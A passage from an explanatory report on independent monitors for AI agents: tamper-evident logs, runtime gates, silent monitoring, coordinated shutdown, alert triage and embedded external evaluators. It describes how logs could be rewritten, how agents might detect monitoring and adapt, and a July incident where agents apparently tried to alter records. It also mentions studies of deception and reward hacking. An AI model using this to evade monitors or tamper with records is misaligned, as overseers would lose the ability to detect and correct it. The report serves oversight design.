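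But testing can't establish very low failure rates. By the same rule, showing that a monitor misses at most one fault in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inserted faults without a miss. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software. They add that, at failure rates this low, experiments cannot confirm that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

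### Simple and capable monitors

Engineers can sometimes avoid this limit by making the monitor simple enough to test completely. The check Barr proposed for the Camry, a reset if the driver is braking and the throttle isn't closing, has two yes-or-no inputs and so only four cases. A rule with 20 such inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer running a thousand tests a second can try in under 18 minutes.

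Nobody can test every possible input to a language model that reads an agent's records. If a record has 1,000 tokens and each could be any of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Testers can try only a sample, and each new version of the model needs a new sample.

But a simple monitor can detect only a narrow range of problems. A rule that blocks an agent from changing files outside its project folder works regardless of how the agent explains its request. It will also allow a change inside the folder that makes a hospital's software calculate the wrong dose. A language model used as the monitor might recognise the error, but it might also make the same mistake as the agent, and the text it reads can influence its verdict.

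Checking every case proves only that the monitor follows its rule. The rule may still be wrong, or its inputs may be false. The transmitter at Texas City could have passed a complete test of its electronics even though it was calibrated for the wrong liquid.

Somebody therefore has to question the rule as well as test it, preferably somebody who doesn't answer to the people who wrote it. At Texas City, the supervisor who wanted to start the tower also signed off the unfinished alarm checks. The auditors at Buncefield were independent, but they checked only that the safety systems existed, so separating the organisations isn't enough. Outside testers may also share the training of the monitor's designers and leave out the same faults, much as programmers at two universities made the same mistakes in geometry. Records of real failures can supply test cases that neither group would have thought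 of.

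## Which independent monitors exist or have been proposed for AI agents?

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which leaves records in several places. Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €1,200. The agent writes in its own log that it paid the invoice. The software that runs its tools records the request, including the amount and the account number. The operating system records a connection to the bank, and the bank statement shows what money left the account. A monitor could use any of these records, but they contain different information, and the agent could influence some more easily than others.

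| Where the monitor observes | What it can see | What it can miss | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | Reasoning, plans and summaries | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong | Nearly all of it |
| The software that runs its tools | Each request and reply | Actions that don't go through those tools | The requests, but not the record if the software has its own protected account |
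| The operating system and network | Files, programs and connections | What an action is for | Very little, unless it gains control of the machine |
| The outside world | The effects of the agent's actions | Harm that appears late or that nobody looks for | Only what its actions really change |

If the invoice were forged, all four records would look normal until the real supplier complained. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a similar problem at a Vietnamese bank. In a trial run alongside the bank's normal work, an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches before a simulated test exposed a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A record of the agent's tool calls would probably have shown every search finishing normally. Finding such a fault requires knowing which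 names should match.

### Recording at the level of the system

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A recorder in the kernel can log each request along with the time, the program and the user account, and an agent running under an ordinary account doesn't have permission to turn the recorder off. Running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, adds protection because a recorder on the real computer keeps working even if the agent gains control of the simulated one.

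The kernel can record a program's actions but not their purpose. Its records might show that a program wrote four kilobytes to a file, but not that the file now contains a wrong dose. They also take up a lot of space. At 500 events a second and 200 bytes per event, one busy machine produces about 8.6 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it from harmless activity.

System-level records are particularly useful for checking other records. If the tool software logs 40 connections in an hour and a network recorder counts 41, either an entry is missing or something reached the network by another route. People can spot this discrepancy without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Comparing the flow into the tower at Texas City with the flow out would have revealed a discrepancy in the same way.

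### Logs that reveal changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. Ordinary file permissions can enforce this until somebody gains administrator rights. A tamper-evident log can't prevent changes either, but it makes them detectable, usually by linking each entry to the previous one with a hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ again means that one item follows the other. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, hash 500 and every hash after it change. An auditor who recomputes the chain will get a final hash that doesn't match the one on record.

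But the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes. The monitor therefore has to send the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a server run by another organisation. If it does this every minute, an intruder can rewrite only about the last minute of entries without leaving evidence. The stored hash also reveals when an intruder has cut off the end of the log.

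Recomputing a long chain takes time, so some designs arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each branch combines the two hashes below it. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries then takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Public logs of this type already help expose wrongly issued website security certificates.

An intact log doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it in time. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts to alter records had affected the logs its monitors saw. But the company linked the activity to its own agents only after the affected firm disclosed a breach.

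### Checking actions before they take effect

Runtime verification checks a system's behavior against a written rule while the system runs. For agents, this check often happens in the software that runs their tools. That software can hold a request until a monitor returns a verdict.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a monitor that sits between an agent and the user's computer. It checks each proposed action against a list of rules, then allows it, denies it or asks the user. It made the expected decision in 13 of 14 tests and took 0.2 milliseconds on average. In the other test, it should have asked the user whether to allow the deletion of a temporary folder, but it blocked the deletion because a rule against deleting the entire disk also matched the command.

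A script sent the test requests, so the results don't show how often a real agent would set off the rules. Aravind calls the program's log tamper-evident, but the tests covered decisions and speed, not attempts to alter the log. The program runs on the same computer as the agent, and Aravind does not claim full protection against an adversary who already controls that computer.

Ferrando tested two monitors together on a simulated agent that repairs computer faults. The agent needed a recent approval and a recent backup before making a repair, and it sent a report afterward. One monitor tracked the order of these events without access to the report's text, while the other read each report's text and destination but had no information about approvals. A script made 34 requests, six of which broke a rule.

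| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Order of events only | 2 | 0 |
| Reports only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The second monitor helped because it saw different information from the first. But Ferrando wrote both the rules and the test cases, so the perfect score shows only that the parts work together. Even if the requests had been a random sample, zero misses in six would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39%, and zero false alarms in 28 with a true false-alarm rate of up to 10%. In four further runs, a small language model chose the actions and the monitor again blocked what it should have, but Ferrando treats these runs only as illustrations.

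### When a monitor sees too little

Ferrando also tested the effect of removing information from the monitors. An agent was allowed to send a report about an incident only if someone had approved that incident. With full information, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the labels that identified incidents, one unsafe report went through, because approval for one incident looked like approval for another. When the approval monitor could see the reporting tool but not the tool that recorded approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

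Ferrando gives a precise condition for avoiding such mistakes. Let view(h) be what a monitor sees of a history h, and answer(h) the correct verdict. A monitor can be right every time only if, for any two histories that can occur,

view(h₁) = view(h₂) implies answer(h₁) = answer(h₂)

If two histories look identical to the monitor but need different verdicts, even a very capable monitor will get one wrong. This matters when designers hide data from a monitor to protect privacy or save time. For each field they hide, they have to ask whether the correct verdict depends on it.

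A monitor that always reaches the right verdict can still fail to prevent harm. Ferrando proves that no unsafe action takes effect if four conditions hold:

1. Every action passes through a gate that can hold it.
2. The gate handles actions one at a time.
3. The monitor rejects every unsafe request.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does block the action.

These conditions are hard to meet. The first fails if a developer forgets to connect even one tool to the gate. Speed is less of a problem, at least for simple rules. Eight monitors that answered immediately raised the time for a tool call from 0.30 to 1.17 milliseconds. A monitor that has to consult a language model would add much more time.

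### Larger tests and a three-layer proposal

Researchers have tested some rule-based monitors on larger sets of tasks, and Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) summarise several results in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases with coding agents, and Agent-C enforced its rules about the order of actions perfectly on retail and airline tasks.

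Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check of this kind can be enough, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers. The first compares a plan with the user's instructions and with policy before the agent has observed anything. The second checks whether the system's certificate covers the current surroundings. The third monitors movements as they happen. Because the layers check different things, a strong one can't make up for a weak one. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all three succeed about 97% of the time (0.99³).

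The main example is a care robot that brings water to patients, and the argument is most convincing for machines like that. An agent that works only with files and messages has no movements to monitor, but it still needs a check on whether its surroundings have changed. The design is a proposal without test results.

OpenAI's coding product uses a tool-call monitor called auto-review. When an agent requests an action that needs special permission, another model examines the request and either asks the user or blocks it. The July tests ran without auto-review. Afterwards, OpenAI applied it to some of the recorded runs and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is more realistic evidence than a script provides, but OpenAI already knew what had happened in those runs and gave no false-alarm rate.

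### Lu's four patterns

Lu's November 2026 article covers monitoring agents during tests, when evaluators sometimes relax safeguards on purpose to see what an agent will do. The agent works in an inner test environment. The monitors, controls and records are outside it, within a second boundary that stays closed even when the inner safeguards are off.

In silent monitoring, the most distinctive of Lu's four patterns, a one-way channel carries records of the agent's actions, tool calls and network traffic to the monitor. The monitor never questions the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or stores findings where the agent could read them. Lu is concerned that an agent that receives these findings could recognise the monitoring and change its behaviour. Keeping the findings out of the reward also avoids training the agent to evade the monitor.

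A gate that blocks requests can't be completely hidden from the agent, because the agent can infer from a refusal that something is checking it. Lu leaves blocking to separate controls with fixed rules, and has the monitor report to people or trigger a shutdown. Evaluators can then watch a failure develop inside the closed boundary instead of stopping it at once. They must stop the test if it could affect real systems, goes beyond agreed limits or becomes too hard to monitor.

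| Pattern | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse supervisors | Several models or people assess a proposed action, each from a different angle | Computing, staff time and slower decisions |
| Independent verifier | Uses protected evidence to check that a safety control has worked | Extra tests and review |
| Silent monitoring | Records behaviour without giving the agent any findings | Computing, storage and review, and the findings don't directly correct the agent |
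| Coordinated shutdown | Stops the agent and all the work it has started or delegated | Reliable records of that work, and possible interruption of unrelated tasks |

The supervisors can still share errors. The verifier is probably the easiest of the four to build well, because checking whether a program is still running doesn't require understanding its task. A simple tool can therefore check a very capable agent. The verifier's result covers only the conditions it checked. Lu recommends stopping the agent first in an emergency and verifying afterwards.

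Coordinated shutdown depends on a protected list of every task that each agent has started, scheduled or handed to another agent. When a stopping condition occurs, a controller uses the list to cancel those tasks, withdraw the agents' access and delete saved instructions that could restart the work. If the list has gaps, the controller may have to stop much more than the agents' own work. The controller also can't reverse effects outside the test environment, such as a message that has already reached another company.

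Lu reports no tests of these patterns. The designs so far compare as follows.

| Design | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWall (Aravind) | Tested with a script | 13 of 14 decisions as expected |
| Two combined monitors (Ferrando) | Tested with a script | All 6 unsafe requests blocked, and none of 28 safe ones |
| AgentSpec (in Bensalem and colleagues) | Tested on coding agents | Unsafe actions prevented in over 90% of cases |
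| Auto-review (OpenAI) | In use, and tested on recorded runs | Most dangerous actions flagged in each run |
| Three layers (Bensalem and colleagues) | Proposed | None |
| Lu's four patterns (Lu) | Proposed | None |

There is little research on how long such results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by their main subject. Of these, 105 are about behaviour in tests, and only 14 are about whether an agent's performance holds up as its memory, tools or surroundings change. A single reviewer selected the papers, and the counts measure how much attention researchers give each subject, not the quality of their work.

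### A million actions and 100 harmful ones

A monitor that performs well in tests can still overwhelm the people who handle its alerts. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, 100 of which are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

correct alerts = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The monitor raises about 10,000 alerts, fewer than 1% of them correct, and misses ten harmful actions. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take one full-time reviewer about 840 hours, or 21 weeks.

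Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly reduce this burden, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts alongside the 90 correct ones, and a reviewer could check them all in two working days.

A second monitor could examine the alerts before a person does. If it confirms 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, 581 alerts remain, of which 81 are correct. But if many of the same harmless actions confuse both monitors, so that the second confirms half of the false alerts, about 5,080 alerts remain.

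Reviewers can also count alerts for whole runs instead of judging each action separately. Suppose the million actions come from 1,000 runs of equal length, and one run contains all 100 harmful actions. A harmless run raises ten alerts on average, while the harmful run raises about 99. If false alarms occur at random, a reviewer who opens only the runs with more than 30 alerts will almost certainly open the harmful run and no others.

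In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be random, since some harmless tasks, such as security testing, look suspicious throughout. Counting alerts also fails when a run contains only one harmful action, because that run would raise about 11 alerts on average, too close to the usual 10 to stand out.

False alarms cause more trouble when the monitor blocks actions automatically. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 37% chance of finishing without a false block. A company might therefore reserve automatic blocking for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, and send other alerts to people.

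Those people then have to interpret each alert correctly. On 27 June, two weeks before the July breach, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the activity of the company's agents. Staff investigated, traced the activity to a test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### Monitoring inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor AI agents that their own staff use. In March, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reported that it had tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses. According to METR, some have since been fixed, and none severely undermined Anthropic's main claims about risk. Anthropic received the full report, and some METR staff received a redacted version.

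OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for each stage of a model's development and use. Researchers keep a model in an isolated environment while they develop it. When employees begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. Models for outside customers have further safeguards against misuse.

Monitoring during internal use can find problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests.

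This approach works only if the monitors cover everywhere models run. In the July incident, the models ran in a research setting without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI now plans to extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It also wants separate controls for preventing, detecting and limiting harm, so that a failure in one doesn't disable the others.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

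A company that runs its own monitor also decides what to do about the results and how much to publish. Outside evaluators could provide a check on this, but until recently they often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's account supports this argument, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

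In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They work in the company's offices, on its equipment, and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. It also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

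Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The EconoTimes article also quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

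In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

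The table shows where the public evidence is thin, but readers can't evaluate the missing parts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most useful on those points, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation may also hold back criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with AI companies, acknowledges that METR challenged redactions only when it had strong reasons and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to evaluators and the public.

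### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI set out its conditions for outside assessors in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the conditions list four areas to test and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

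In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. This review could reveal a weak test even when every model passes it.

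OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He thinks the programme may still satisfy a separate commitment that OpenAI made under a White House accord.

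EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that the access restrictions could leave Apollo Research unable to determine whether OpenAI's models might act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it. The assessors' right to explain such limits is therefore valuable, because without an explanation readers could mistake a report that found no problems for evidence that none exist.

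### Laws, standards and guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

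"High-risk" refers mainly to particular uses, such as hiring staff or deciding who gets credit, so an agent that only writes ordinary software may not be covered. The logging article also doesn't require providers to prevent the AI system from changing the log, so a provider could record events as required and still lack an independent monitor.

Functional-safety standards cover independence in more detail, but most were written for conventional equipment and software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers both the use of AI inside a safety function and the use of conventional safety functions to protect against AI-controlled equipment. The second arrangement is closer to an independent monitor. The report's guidance is not binding. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Tuan and Sanyal point out that aircraft, medical and car software have established standards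 for checks before use, while AI agents in businesses have no equivalent.

Governments have also begun to address AI testing. Lu cites two pieces of guidance from 2026. One, from the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA, covers preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The other, from the Australian Signals Directorate, covers securing AI test environments.

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), an international group of more than 100 contributors, propose ten broader principles for agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. These include auditability, monitoring during operation and the ability to interrupt an agent. The group warns that some of the practices behind these principles are much less mature than others, especially for groups of agents that work together. They also call for research on how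 people can verify oversight that developers have delegated to other AI systems.
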